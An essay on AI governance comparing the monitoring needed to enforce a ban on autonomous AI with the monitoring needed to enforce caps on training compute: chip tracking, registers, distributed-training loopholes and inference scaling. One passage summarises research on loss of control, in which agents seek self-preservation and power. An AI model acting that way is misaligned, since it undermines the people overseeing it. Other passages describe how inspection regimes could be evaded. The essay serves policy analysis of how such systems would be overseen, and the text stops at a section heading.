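# Why banning AI autonomy demands more intrusive monitoring than capping training compute

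## Two ways to limit AI and how to compare the monitoring they need

A government can limit artificial intelligence (AI) by law by restricting either what goes into a system or what the system does. A compute cap takes the first approach, setting a ceiling on the computation, or "compute", that a developer may use to train a model. An autonomy ban takes the second, forbidding anyone to build or run systems that act on their own beyond a stated degree. Both rules need inspectors. To enforce a compute cap, they might count chips or read electricity meters. To enforce an autonomy ban, they might need logs of everything a system did for a customer, who may well object to the inspection.

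### A model that answers, and the same model made to act

Suppose a bookkeeper at a small firm uses a language model, a system that takes in text and produces text, to answer questions about the firm's accounts. The model consists of billions or trillions of numbers, called weights. In training, a computer repeatedly adjusts these weights to improve the model's score on some task, as the physicist Anthony Aguirre explains in *Keep the Future Human* (2025). A training run is the computation that produces or changes a model's weights.

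Engineers measure a training run in FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation on a chip. FLOP/s is the number of operations per second. A single chip that performs 10¹⁵ FLOP/s would need more than 300 years to complete a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP. Ten thousand such chips, if they never idled, would finish in under twelve days. This is why the largest training runs happen in large buildings that use a lot of electricity.

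When the bookkeeper asks which customers are more than thirty days late, a computer runs the finished weights to produce the answer. This is called inference, and it doesn't change the weights. It also takes far less compute than training. As a rule of thumb, the usual kind of model uses about two operations per weight for each word or fragment of a word, so a thousand-fragment answer from a model with a trillion weights takes the same chip about two seconds. About five billion such answers would use as much compute as the training run.

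Now a contractor writes a short program around the model. The program gives the model the list of unpaid invoices and asks what someone who wanted them paid would do next. If the answer is to email a customer, the program sends the email, waits for the reply, adds it to the next question and asks again. The program has the password to the firm's mailbox and, if the contractor is careless, to its bank account. Ordinary software of this sort is called scaffolding, and it turns the question-answering model into an agent without another training run. An agent is a system that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools and reacting to the results.

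The contractor could also fine-tune the model, or train it further, usually with a small fraction of the original compute. Fine-tuning changes the weights and can make a model more inclined to pursue goals. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, note that a model trained only to predict human text has no goals of its own, and that developers typically add them by training it further on instructions and on people's ratings of its answers. They add that suitable scaffolding can make even the untuned model work toward a goal.

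The autonomy of the bookkeeper's agent depends on its deployment configuration, meaning the permissions, tools, time limits and approval settings under which the model runs. The agent has little autonomy if the program waits for the bookkeeper to click "send" before each email. The contractor can give it much more by deleting the line of code that makes the program wait, without changing the model.

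### Who wants each rule, and why

Aguirre wants hard caps on training compute and a separate limit on the rate of inference. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit, has also proposed caps. The appeal is largely practical, because an inspector can measure compute, although Aguirre grants in the chapter of his essay called *How to not build AGI* that total compute is a very imperfect proxy for what a system can do, and so for how dangerous it is. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists, gives more detailed reasons. Large clusters of chips are physical, so they are easier to monitor than data or algorithms. Governments can also withhold chips much more easily than ideas, which anyone can copy. And supply is concentrated, with one company, TSMC, making roughly 90% of the most advanced AI chips.

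The case against autonomous systems starts from the fact that nobody yet knows how to set an agent's goals reliably. Bengio and colleagues describe two ways this can go wrong. A goal put into words has loopholes, which a system that optimises hard for the goal may exploit. Or the system may learn a goal that matches the intended one throughout testing but diverges from it later. Almost any goal is easier to reach for a system that stays switched on and gains resources, so they expect self-preservation and power-seeking to emerge even where the original goal was innocuous. If such a system were also superhuman at persuasion or hacking, people could lose control permanently. Bengio and colleagues don't claim to know how likely this is. They make the precautionary argument that when a harm could be as bad as human extinction and its probability is unknown, developers should not build the systems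 to find out.

As an alternative, they propose a "Scientist AI" that would explain the world without acting on it. They treat agency as a combination of intelligence, affordances (the range of actions open to a system) and goal-directedness (a preference for some outcomes over others), each a matter of degree. In their view, a dangerous agent needs all three, so removing any one would prevent most kinds of loss of control. The Scientist AI would keep the intelligence but have no lasting goal and no freedom in what it outputs. Given a question and a candidate answer, it would return the probability that the answer is true. Researchers could use it to form hypotheses and design experiments. It could also check other companies' agents by estimating whether their proposed actions would cause harm.

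Scientist AI is still a research plan. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that researchers have so far tried the methods it depends on only on narrow problems, with networks much smaller than those of leading models, and that companies have strong commercial reasons to build agents instead. For a regulator, their more awkward admission is that a user could turn a Scientist AI into an agent by repeatedly asking it what an agent would do to reach some goal and having outside software carry out the answers, as the contractor did with the invoices. They propose technical guardrails and say that legislation and treaties will also be needed. They don't draft an autonomy ban, but a law based on their argument would have to cover the contractor as well as the laboratory.

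IANS reported in *US lawmakers seek controls on rogue AI* (2026) that two members of the US Congress introduced a bill in September 2026 to set national standards for identifying, monitoring and shutting down dangerous AI agents on government and corporate networks.

Other proposals limit capability, meaning what a system can do, whether or not it ever does it. In November 2026 OpenAI suggested industry-wide limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities. According to Anews's *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), the initial threshold would depend on whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour. Some bills combine types of limit. A US proposal covered in The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* combines a capability-based ban with a pause for systems above 10²⁵ operations of training compute.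 A British bill, discussed in Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?*, would ban systems able to defeat human authorities and would also monitor the inputs needed to build them.

### Monitoring, verification and enforcement

Getting people to follow a rule involves three separate tasks, though all three are often called "monitoring". Monitoring, in the narrower sense, is gathering evidence, such as power meter readings from a data centre or a developer's own report of its training runs. Verification is showing that the evidence is true, for example that nobody tampered with the meter and that the report leaves nothing out. Enforcement is acting on the evidence, for example with a fine or a court order to stop.

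*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) separates verification from enforcement in the same way, and cites nuclear non-proliferation as a precedent. The International Atomic Energy Agency checks whether states comply, and refers apparent breaches to other states, mainly through the UN Security Council, for them to deal with. Some AI hardware could both verify compliance and enforce it. For example, a chip with a lock that prevents it from running a forbidden computation verifies compliance by making the violation impossible. Baker and colleagues are wary of such devices, and suggest requiring several parties to approve any use of them for enforcement.

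Inspectors need to verify that the activity a company has declared complies with the rule, and that no undeclared activity exists. The first check is easier because they can start with a known building and records that the company has handed over. For the second, they have to consider everyone who might be hiding activity. Both checks have to be done well, because a cheat will exploit the weaker one.

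Baker and colleagues keep the search for undeclared activity manageable by looking only for uses of thousands of AI chips over several months. They warn that verifying small-scale computing might require inspectors to intrude on lower-performance clusters and even consumer hardware. Inspectors would also need more precise methods, because checks based on sampling and approximation can fail to distinguish a small violation from statistical noise. Baker and colleagues concede that their restriction could miss dangerous activity, since it is not clear that an advanced model has to run at large scale to be dangerous.

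A government can't tell whether a rule is worth having just from the monitoring it needs. Even if an inspector proved that a developer stayed under a compute limit, the resulting model might still be dangerous. Intrusive monitoring is one drawback to weigh against whatever the rule achieves.

### How to measure intrusiveness

How intrusive an inspection is depends on how many parties it covers, what the inspectors read and how often, and what unrelated information they learn.

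Monitoring can involve reading counts, metadata, content or code. Counts are numbers such as chips owned or FLOP spent. Metadata covers who used a system, when and how much. Content is what the user asked for and what the system said and did. Code is the software, including any scaffolding. Counts usually reveal the least, but whether content or code is more sensitive depends on who is being monitored. A hospital would probably rather hand over its scheduling software than its patients' messages, while an AI company might well prefer to show an inspector some chat logs than its training code.

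Two familiar ways of keeping track of cars show how the parts fit together.

| | Vehicle register | Recording of every journey |
|---|---|---|
| Parties covered | Every owner | Every driver, and in practice many passengers |
| What officials read | Owner, address, number plate, model | Routes, times and stops |
| How often | At sale and renewal | Continuously |
| Unrelated matters exposed | Little beyond the address | Clinics, places of worship, whom the driver visits at night |

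The vehicle register covers millions of people and few of them mind, so we can't compare the two schemes by the number of parties alone. Almost all of the difference between them is in the other three rows. A register is enough to enforce a rule about ownership, but it can't show whether anybody drove drunk. Enforcing a rule about conduct requires observing some of that conduct. States still forbid drunk driving without recording every journey, because police test some drivers at the roadside and courts deal with others after a crash. A ban on a kind of behaviour therefore needs a way to catch enough violations, which may take far less than watching everyone. How much is enough depends on how much harm a single undetected violation can do, and people who disagree about the danger of AI agents will disagree about that too.

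Even counts can be sensitive. The UN Scientific Advisory Board warns that basic facts such as the location or capacity of a country's computing could reveal strategic information, and that states may resist verification for this reason. Baker and colleagues also worry that unrestrained verification could concentrate information and power with whoever runs it.

### The claim and the replies to it

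The bookkeeper's office illustrates the argument that an autonomy ban needs more intrusive monitoring than a compute cap. A large training run needs thousands of chips in a place that inspectors can find, and they can count its operations without reading anyone's mail. A system's autonomy depends partly on its scaffolding and deployment configuration, which a user can change in an afternoon and which are mixed up with the user's own affairs. One objection is that compute caps grow intrusive too. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre calls his own scheme "minimally invasive" but expects faster hardware to bring smaller and smaller clusters under it, perhaps even individual chips. Another objection is that if most agents depend on models from a few companies, inspectors could police autonomy at those companies without inspecting users such as the bookkeeper. Privacy-preserving checks might also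 narrow the gap. The UN Scientific Advisory Board describes chips that can run an agreed test on a private model and reveal only the result, though it doubts that they would withstand every state-level attacker. Finally, a government might need little routine inspection if liability after harm, including liability without proof of fault, made developers and users careful enough.

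## Enforcing a compute cap step by step

An inspector enforcing a limit on compute needs to know which quantity the law limits. If a company owns 50,000 AI chips, a cap on chip ownership would limit how many it may have, usually by their combined speed in FLOP/s, regardless of how it uses them. A compute cap would let the company keep all 50,000 but limit the total FLOP in each training run. A cap on inference rate would limit the FLOP/s that a finished model may use while it runs. People often confuse these limits, and Baker and colleagues use "compute cap" for the ownership rule.

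The ownership rule needs the least monitoring. According to Baker and colleagues, an inspector only has to ask owners what chips they have and check that no large cluster is missing from their answers. The inspector doesn't need to know how they use the chips, because a company with too many is in breach even if it never switches them on.

A cap on training runs limits how chips are used, so the inspector now has to check that the company did the training it declared, that each run stayed under the limit, and that nobody trained anything else on a known cluster. Baker and colleagues point out that if the inspector can reliably tell how much compute went into developing models, the rest of the company's computing needs no detailed check. A cloud company could sort its customers' work into training and other uses, for example, or the owner could lock some chips into small groups that are impractical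 for training.

An inspector enforcing a cap on inference rate ignores training compute and measures how fast a system runs. Speed is measured per system, and a thousand chips serving a thousand unrelated customers don't form a single fast system. Aguirre wants his limit to cover connected networks and the software around them, so an inspector would also have to know which chips are working together.

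### Two proposals and their numbers

In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre proposes capping the total computation behind a model's output at 10²⁷ FLOP and its inference rate at 10²⁰ FLOP/s. Companies would report on any model above 10²⁵ FLOP or 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. They would start with good-faith estimates every quarter and eventually attach to each output a cryptographic proof of the compute behind it. The H100, a common Nvidia AI chip, performs about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, so the reporting threshold for inference rate corresponds to about 1,000 H100s and the cap to about 100,000.

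The other proposal, a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), sets a training limit a thousand times lower. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition that bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Developers would need the coalition's approval for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, and the coalition would monitor those runs. Smaller runs would have no oversight. Models that exist when the treaty starts may already exceed the limit, and many people will have downloaded copies, so for existing models the draft bans only further training that uses more than 10²³ FLOP.

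The draft also requires owners to register any set of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s and to keep it in a monitored facility. It doesn't limit how many registered chips a company may own. Sixteen H100s cost around $500,000 in 2025. MIRI's *Summary* of the draft compares them to the cluster of a well-funded university lab, so the rule would affect some academics but not hobbyists.

Sixteen unregistered chips running at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s each could in theory perform 1.6 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s. Chips in a real training run spend part of their time waiting for data, so suppose they manage half of that, or 8 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP would then take 1.25 × 10⁸ seconds, or about four years, and a run of 10²² FLOP would take about 14 days. Scher and colleagues give two years for the larger run and 7.3 days for the smaller one, because they assume a less precise number format in which the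 H100 works about twice as fast.

The registration limit makes the banned runs impractically slow on small clusters, so inspectors don't need to look inside those clusters. The limit does little to enforce the 10²² threshold, which anyone with 16 chips could cross undetected in two weeks. Scher and colleagues accept this gap because models trained at that scale have so far appeared harmless.

### Tracing chips from the factory

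The tracing starts at the factories because there are few of them. Nvidia designs most AI chips, and probably only two or three plants support the TSMC process used to make most of these chips. Two or three companies dominate the supply of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside the processor. Scher and colleagues would post monitors where companies make the memory and the processors, and follow the parts through packaging, testing and assembly into servers. China's emerging supply chain complicates this, but they still think the monitoring is quite feasible.

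An inspector at this stage sees production counts, serial numbers and shipping records. These reveal trade secrets, such as a manufacturer's output and its customers' orders, but not what the customers do with the chips. The same factories also make phone chips, which inspectors could mostly ignore because AI chips are easy to recognise from their large memory and specialised circuits for multiplying matrices.

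Chips are harder to track after their first sale. Under the draft treaty, governments would have to give 14 days' notice before anyone moved registered chips, and the coalition would have to approve the move. Broken chips would stay registered until an official certified their destruction. Otherwise an owner could report working chips as scrapped and set them up somewhere else.

Scher and colleagues estimate that between 100,000 and a million H100s have been smuggled into China. A cluster of 100,000 of them running at half speed could perform 10²⁴ FLOP in under six hours. The chips are presumably scattered among many buyers, which makes assembling such a cluster harder, but enforcing a low cap still requires more than tracking new chips.

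Smuggling comes to light when an auditor visits a buyer and the chips aren't there, or when a repair shop keeps servicing chips that nobody in the country could lawfully have bought. Siasat's *US senators target China tech loopholes* reports that two American senators want to extend the time limit for bringing export cases from five years to ten, because smuggling frequently takes longer than five years to uncover and prosecute. A forbidden training run could take only a few weeks, so it could finish long before anyone discovers the smuggling.

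Chips that prove their own location would shorten this delay. Aguirre describes a method that depends mostly on the speed of light. A station sends the chip a message, and the chip signs it with a secret key built into the hardware and sends it back. If the reply arrives within two milliseconds, the round trip was at most about 600 km, so the chip is no more than about 300 km away. Using several stations can narrow down the position, and the method doesn't reveal what the chip is computing.

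In late 2026 the United States was close to requiring something like this for exported chips. The Chip Security Act would make chipmakers track the location of advanced chips and tell the government if they suspect a prohibited user has them (The Standard, *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*). Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that congressional leaders had agreed to attach the bill to the annual defence act, which Congress still had to pass.

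The industry's position on whether tracking is possible has shifted. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that Bill Foster, a congressman who cosponsored the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him they could do it, though they put nothing in writing and the company did not confirm it. According to The Standard, Nvidia has since announced that it will require certain cloud companies outside the United States to use its own location tracking. The announcement is better evidence that tracking is feasible than a private remark, although tracking that works on cooperative customers may not work on smugglers.

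The bill also leaves a lot open. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version that a House committee passed in March 2026. That version gives the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to require a security mechanism on covered chips. The mechanism could be a location signal, but other kinds are permitted, including "periodic" on-site audits. Rehman objects that an owner who knows when the auditor is coming can move chips in or out beforehand. Rehman has no legal background, but this is a practical objection and seems right. Even with surprise audits, the bill would fall well short of a compute cap, because it doesn't apply to chips in American data centres and deals only with where chips abroad are located, not with what they are used for.

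### Registering the owners

A register turns sales records into a list of who holds which chips. Under MIRI's draft, each government would have 120 days to find the clusters above the 16-chip limit, move them into declared facilities and submit a register. The register would list the location, type and number of the chips, their serial numbers where available, and how they are connected. Governments would update it at least every 90 days.

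Baker and colleagues consider this kind of information much less sensitive than declarations about use, which would contain model weights and algorithms that a company's rivals could profit from directly. A list of data centres might help an enemy choose targets, but the United States and the Soviet Union, which had more reason to worry about this, told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were.

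Besides requiring a list, the draft treaty would make owners of clusters below about 1,000 H100s move their chips into a larger monitored facility and use them remotely. Scher and colleagues don't think this is especially onerous, since many organisations already rent computing from the cloud. But it might be onerous for a hospital that bought 50 chips so that patient records would never leave the building. The inspector wouldn't read the records, but the hospital would lose physical custody of the machines that hold them.

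To catch owners who don't declare all their chips, inspectors would compare the register with several years of sales records from chipmakers, distributors and server companies. If a company bought 400 chips and declared 100, it would have to produce the other 300 or show who has them now. International inspectors could check samples of these records instead of reading every customer's orders.

### Searching for undeclared clusters

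Sales records won't reveal every hidden stock of chips, particularly if the owner bought through intermediaries or began hoarding before the rule came into force. Scher and colleagues insist on finding old chips as well as tracking new ones. They argue that the danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the world's total.

How hard a cluster is to find depends mostly on its size. The table combines their timetable and methods with each cluster's power draw, at 700 watts per H100, and the time the cluster would need for a run of 10²⁴ FLOP at half speed.

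| Number of H100s | Power for the chips alone | Time for 10²⁴ FLOP | Target for registration | Useful ways to find the cluster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 70 MW | 6 hours | Day 1 | Satellite images, sales records, inspections |
| 10,000 | 7 MW | 2 days | Day 1 | Satellite images, sales records, inspections |
| 1,000 | 700 kW | 23 days | Day 10 | Sales records, interviews, inspections |
| 100 | 70 kW | 8 months | Day 100 | Interviews, inspections, sting operations |
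| 16 | 11 kW | 4 years | Year 2 | Payments for handing chips in, sting operations |
| 1 | 0.7 kW | 63 years | Never | None |

The largest clusters need substations and give off heat that satellites can detect. Sixteen chips draw only about as much power as a home electric-car charger, so satellites won't detect them. Because most chips sit in a few large clusters, inspectors could account for most of the world's AI computing quickly, but the search for the remaining small sites could still take two years.

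At this stage, a compute cap begins to affect people who have nothing to do with AI. An aluminium smelter uses as much power as a large data centre, and Scher and colleagues suggest that inspectors might visit every smelter to make sure that nobody has secretly converted one into a data centre. Each visit would be short, since anyone inside can see whether the building contains molten metal or server racks. Interviews with cooling engineers and undercover offers to sell chips intrude more on private dealings, but they are ordinary police methods, and investigators would use them on suspects or people likely to know something.

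A government that hides its own cluster also controls the local inspectors, so the draft relies instead on foreign intelligence, whistleblowers and challenge inspections, which one country can request at short notice when it suspects another.

Someone could also evade the 16-chip limit by keeping thousands of chips in small groups, each below the limit, and training one model across all of them over the internet. The draft treaty already forbade this, but violations wouldn't be easy to detect. An inspector who found one group would see a lawful number of chips, and the owner could deny that they were part of anything larger.

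MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) therefore adds a limit on memory. Owners would have to register any set of chips with more than 1,280 GB of high-bandwidth memory, the total in sixteen H100s, even if the set's combined speed is below the old limit. Each unregistered site could then hold fewer chips. MIRI estimates that a cheat would need five times as many sites and nearly twice the money. The operation would involve tens of thousands of sites, each with technicians who might report it.

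These estimates come from a simulator that extrapolates from published experiments to sizes nobody has tried, so the exact factors are uncertain. The direction is easier to believe, since an operation with more sites has more staff and purchases to hide. Honest owners would also have to register some clusters that were previously too slow to count.

### Checking what the declared clusters run

Enforcement of an ownership cap would end here, but a cap on training runs also requires the inspector to look at what the registered chips are doing. The least intrusive way to do that is to estimate how much computation a cluster performed, compare it with the total work the owner declared, and ask about any difference.

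A data centre running 10,000 H100s at half speed for 30 days performs about 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If it declares only 10²⁵ FLOP of work, 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP is unaccounted for. An inspector enforcing Aguirre's cap might not care, because that is less than a third of the amount a company has to report and far below the 10²⁷ limit, but under MIRI's cap it could be three forbidden training runs.

The estimate is uncertain because, even with the power meters and similar sensors that Baker and colleagues suggest, the inspector has to assume how efficiently the owner used the chips. An owner who secretly exceeds the assumed efficiency can do computation that isn't counted. Assuming high efficiency guards against this, but then an honest owner with inefficient software can't account for the difference. In the example above, a 10% error is already larger than MIRI's entire limit. This kind of bookkeeping could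 support a cap of 10²⁷ FLOP fairly comfortably, but for a cap of 10²⁴, inspectors at large data centres would need to look more closely at the work itself.

Some of the tools exist. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reviews 20 mechanisms and rates how ready each one is. Cloud companies already collect billing records that show which chips a customer used and for how long. Software can also tell training from other work by its pattern of power and network use. Researchers have reached 95% accuracy across ten kinds of model with cooperative users, but nobody has systematically tested how well this works on disguised training runs. Data centres also meter their electricity, but a climate simulation can use power in much the same way as a training run, and Ansari found no published rate of false alarms.

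Restricting the cables between chips may be simpler than any of these. With 2025 methods, training needs much faster connections between chips than inference does. Scher and colleagues propose slow cables for chips that only run finished models, so an inspector can check the wiring without seeing anyone's questions or answers. This works only as long as training needs fast connections.

MIRI's draft treaty requires much more than counting chips for permitted runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. The developer must hand over all of its training code and give inspectors supervised access to all of its training data. An American and a Chinese inspector, both present at the site, must approve the run in writing before it starts. The data could include medical records, bank details and trade secrets, so the draft requires a log of who looked at what and forbids inspectors to take any of it away. Inspectors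 read the code partly because the treaty also restricts research into new training methods.

Aguirre expects far less intrusive monitoring. He argues that because the supply chain is so concentrated, a handful of large companies could verify the limits through telemetry, the readings that hardware sends back automatically. Inspectors would have no direct access to data or models, and outsiders could examine the monitoring software to confirm that it recorded nothing else. A company could license a chip for a fixed amount of training, after which the chip would stop until it received a new licence. To cap the inference rate, each chip could carry a list of the other chips it may connect to, which would limit how many can work together. An inspector could then enforce this cap without knowing what the system was asked to do.

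Aguirre says that current chips already contain what a first version of enforcement needs. This claim seems defensible for companies that want to obey the law, but much less so for a state determined to cheat. H100s have counters that track their operations, but Ansari notes that engineers designed them for debugging and that software can access them. Secure metering built into the chip would take 18 months to four years to develop and about four more years to spread widely enough. Scher and colleagues think that owners could probably bypass any remote monitoring available today. They want inspectors on site and any chips whose activity the inspectors can't verify switched off.

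Governments have little experience with these steps under existing law. Ansari found that the European Union, the United States and the United Kingdom had all relied on companies' self-reported figures, and that none had an independent technical way to check them.

Whistleblowers and interviews may reveal false declarations that instruments miss. Baker and colleagues list who would know about each kind of violation. An undeclared data centre involves researchers, builders, security guards, chip suppliers and whoever pays the electricity bill. A secret training run in a known data centre involves researchers and the staff who manage the machines. If a company runs the training it declared but lies about the details, the secret may be confined to the researchers, the managers who ordered it and the engineers who fooled the sensors. Whistleblowers and interviews are therefore more likely to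 expose hidden chips than lies about how known chips were used.

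## Why a compute cap needs closer inspection over time

Developers can train a better model with the same amount of compute each year, so inspectors could enforce a fixed compute cap perfectly while developers lawfully built the systems it was supposed to prevent. To stop them, governments would have to keep lowering the cap, limit the compute people use to run models, or slow the research that reduces the compute needed for training. Each of these would require more inspection than checking large training runs. This is the most serious objection to the claim that a compute cap is the less intrusive rule, because that may be true only at first.

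### Better algorithms make small clusters matter

In their draft treaty for MIRI, Scher and colleagues assume that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls threefold each year. At that rate, a capability that needs 10²⁴ FLOP today, the most their treaty allows in one training run, would need 10²⁴ ÷ 3⁵, or about 4 × 10²¹ FLOP, in five years. Sixteen H100s, the most that anyone may keep unregistered, could then reach it in six days instead of the four years they would need today, and the run would be too small to need approval.

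The table repeats the calculation for other rates of progress, with the chips running at half speed as before. The last column gives the compute a developer would need today to match what a run of 10²⁴ FLOP will achieve in five years.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Compute needed after five years | Time on 16 H100s | Today's equivalent of a 10²⁴ FLOP run in five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2× | 3 × 10²² FLOP | 45 days | 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
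| 3× | 4 × 10²¹ FLOP | 6 days | 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
| 6× | 1.3 × 10²⁰ FLOP | 4.5 hours | 8 × 10²⁷ FLOP |
| 10× | 10¹⁹ FLOP | 21 minutes | 10²⁹ FLOP |

The last column is probably more worrying. MIRI's draft leaves models above 10²⁴ FLOP in circulation, so a small cluster that reproduces today's 10²⁴ FLOP model adds little danger. But after five years of threefold progress, a developer who obeyed the cap could match a run of about 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP today. The largest training runs have probably only recently passed 10²⁶ FLOP, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). At sixfold progress, that developer would pass the equivalent of Aguirre's much higher cap of 10²⁷ FLOP.

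Governments could lower the cap each year to keep capability where it was, but they would have to lower the limit on unregistered chips too. A limit of sixteen H100s would fall to five after a year, fewer than two after two years, and less than one after three. Scher and colleagues warn that ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous if the trend continued. They don't know whether anyone could monitor those computers, and think it would be wrong to try.

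Cheaper hardware adds to the problem. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that computation per dollar increases by a factor of about 1.3 each year. Together with a threefold yearly improvement in algorithms, this cuts the cost of a given capability almost fourfold a year.

### How fast is the compute requirement falling?

Nobody knows this rate well. The threefold figure comes from a 2024 analysis by Ho and colleagues, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 64 on updated data. *The Price of Progress* (2025) also finds about threefold, based on how fast the price of running open models at a given level of performance falls after removing the effect of cheaper hardware. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of two to six. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which combines many tests into one scale of capability, has a central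 estimate of six, but its results for different model families range from one (no progress) to 50.

Anson Ho, who worked on some of these estimates, reviews them in *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), published by the research organisation Epoch AI. His best guess is tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and 50-fold. Researchers have few data points to fit because companies often don't publish their training compute and models soon reach the top score on any one test.

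The highest estimate here, from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, is based on the models that reached each capability level with the least compute so far, and partly on the author's subjective weights. A rate of 60× per year can't last long, because after five years sixteen chips would train the 10²⁴ FLOP model in under a second.

A compute cap might itself slow the growth in algorithmic efficiency. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to explain an estimate that algorithms became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. They removed modern components from a small model, one at a time and in combination, and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same score. Even after adding other researchers' results, they could explain a gain of less than 100 times at small scale.

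They then compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the older LSTM design at a range of sizes. The transformer was 7.9 times as efficient at reaching an easy target and 29 times as efficient at reaching a harder one. Its advantage grew with the amount of compute. Much of what looks like a steady flow of inventions may therefore be a few inventions that help more as developers use more compute.

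If that is right, a cap that stops spending from growing also stops some of the progress. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* argues that past efficiency would have appeared to improve much less without the growth in compute. A cheat with sixteen chips would also benefit less from these inventions than a large developer does.

The evidence for this is still limited. Gundlach and colleagues trained models with fewer than 30 million weights and extrapolated across about five orders of magnitude. Ho thinks better training data explains much of the progress, and notes that models improved in the year before he wrote even though training compute grew little. A compute cap wouldn't stop anyone from improving data.

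It also would not stop distillation, in which a developer trains a small model to imitate a larger one. Ho gives the example of DistilBERT, a language model that kept 97% of the larger model's capabilities with about 3% of its training compute. Distillation helps a developer who is cheating catch up with existing models rather than pass them, but under MIRI's draft there would be many strong models to copy.

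Threefold a year still seems a reasonable figure for planning, but it isn't a forecast. Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, which is nearly two years of progress at the threefold rate. A cap reviewed once a year could be badly out of date after one such discovery.

### Compute spent after training

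Developers can also improve a model's answers without further training, by letting it reason for longer or try many solutions. In *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025), the Oxford researcher Toby Ord gives a rule of thumb that ten times as much inference compute helps about as much as five times as much training compute. By this rule, a model trained at MIRI's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP and given 10,000 times the usual inference compute could perform like one trained with about 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Ord rounds this to 10²⁷, which is Aguirre's limit.

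The thousand-fragment answer that took one chip two seconds would now take the same chip five and a half hours. Sixteen chips could produce it in about twenty minutes if the work divided evenly among them. This is too much computation for everyday questions, but someone with a few important tasks could still run it. Inference is also easier than training to spread across several sites, so inspectors who look for large data centres might not find it.

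Substituting inference compute for training compute has limits. Ord notes that many techniques stop benefiting from more inference beyond a certain point, although developers are quickly raising that point. The extra compute helps most when answers can be checked objectively, as in mathematics and programming. Ord was also writing when larger training runs seemed to be giving disappointing results. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says training compute for the largest models is still growing about fivefold a year, but it agrees that extra inference improves a model after training. The loophole therefore exists whether or not training runs keep growing.

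Governments could count inference towards the cap, but then the same model might be lawful for one customer and unlawful for another who ran it longer. Ord points out that training thresholds regulate dangerous objects, and counting inference would turn them into rules about dangerous uses. He suggests two thresholds instead. One would cover every model above 10²⁶ FLOP of pre-training, the large initial training run. The other would start lower, perhaps at 10²⁴ FLOP, and cover only models that developers had trained further to make good use of extra inference.

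Ord concedes that this is more complicated and leaves fewer bright lines. Inspectors would still monitor developers, not their customers, but counting operations would no longer be enough. They would also have to find out what the further training was for, probably by reading code and data.

Developers can also use inference to produce training data. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero used a slow search to choose good moves, trained its network to predict those moves quickly, and then repeated the process with the improved network. Ord thinks language-model developers could do something similar by having a model reason at length and training its successor on the results. An inspector who counted only the successor's training run would miss the compute that produced its data. To count that compute, the inspector would have to trace where the data came from.

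In *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025), Nicholas Caputo considers making cloud companies report large uses of inference. They would report any use that exceeded the model's training compute by some amount, with exceptions for authorised uses and trusted customers. Regulators would then investigate whether the use was dangerous. Caputo accepts that this is more intrusive than looking for large training runs, because a drug company and a criminal gang might use the same amount of compute, so somebody has to learn what it was for.

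The bookkeeper would never reach such a trigger, but neither would someone who used 10,000 times the usual compute on each of a few questions. It would take about 50,000 such answers to match a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP. A trigger low enough to catch this person would also expose many more ordinary customers to investigation. Caputo adds that the scheme could fail entirely if dangerous uses don't need unusual amounts of compute.

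Scher and colleagues agree that it is much easier to verify that nobody is training a new model than that an existing one isn't doing dangerous work. Their draft concentrates on training, partly because in August 2025 existing models didn't obviously seem able to speed up research towards superintelligence by much. That judgement may not last. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports that the people who work on Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, merged very-high-effort code on about 2% of working days in the second quarter of 2025 and about 8% a year later, which Epoch AI takes as a sign of help from AI. This evidence is indirect, but it points towards faster research and a greater need to monitor inference.

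Aguirre's limit on the rate of inference wouldn't require inspectors to read what customers do, but it would need regular tightening. Epoch AI reported in November 2026 that the world's capacity to run agents had grown 4.6 times in a year, while its raw compute had grown 2.6 times. A fixed limit in FLOP/s would therefore allow more agent work each year.

### Restricting research

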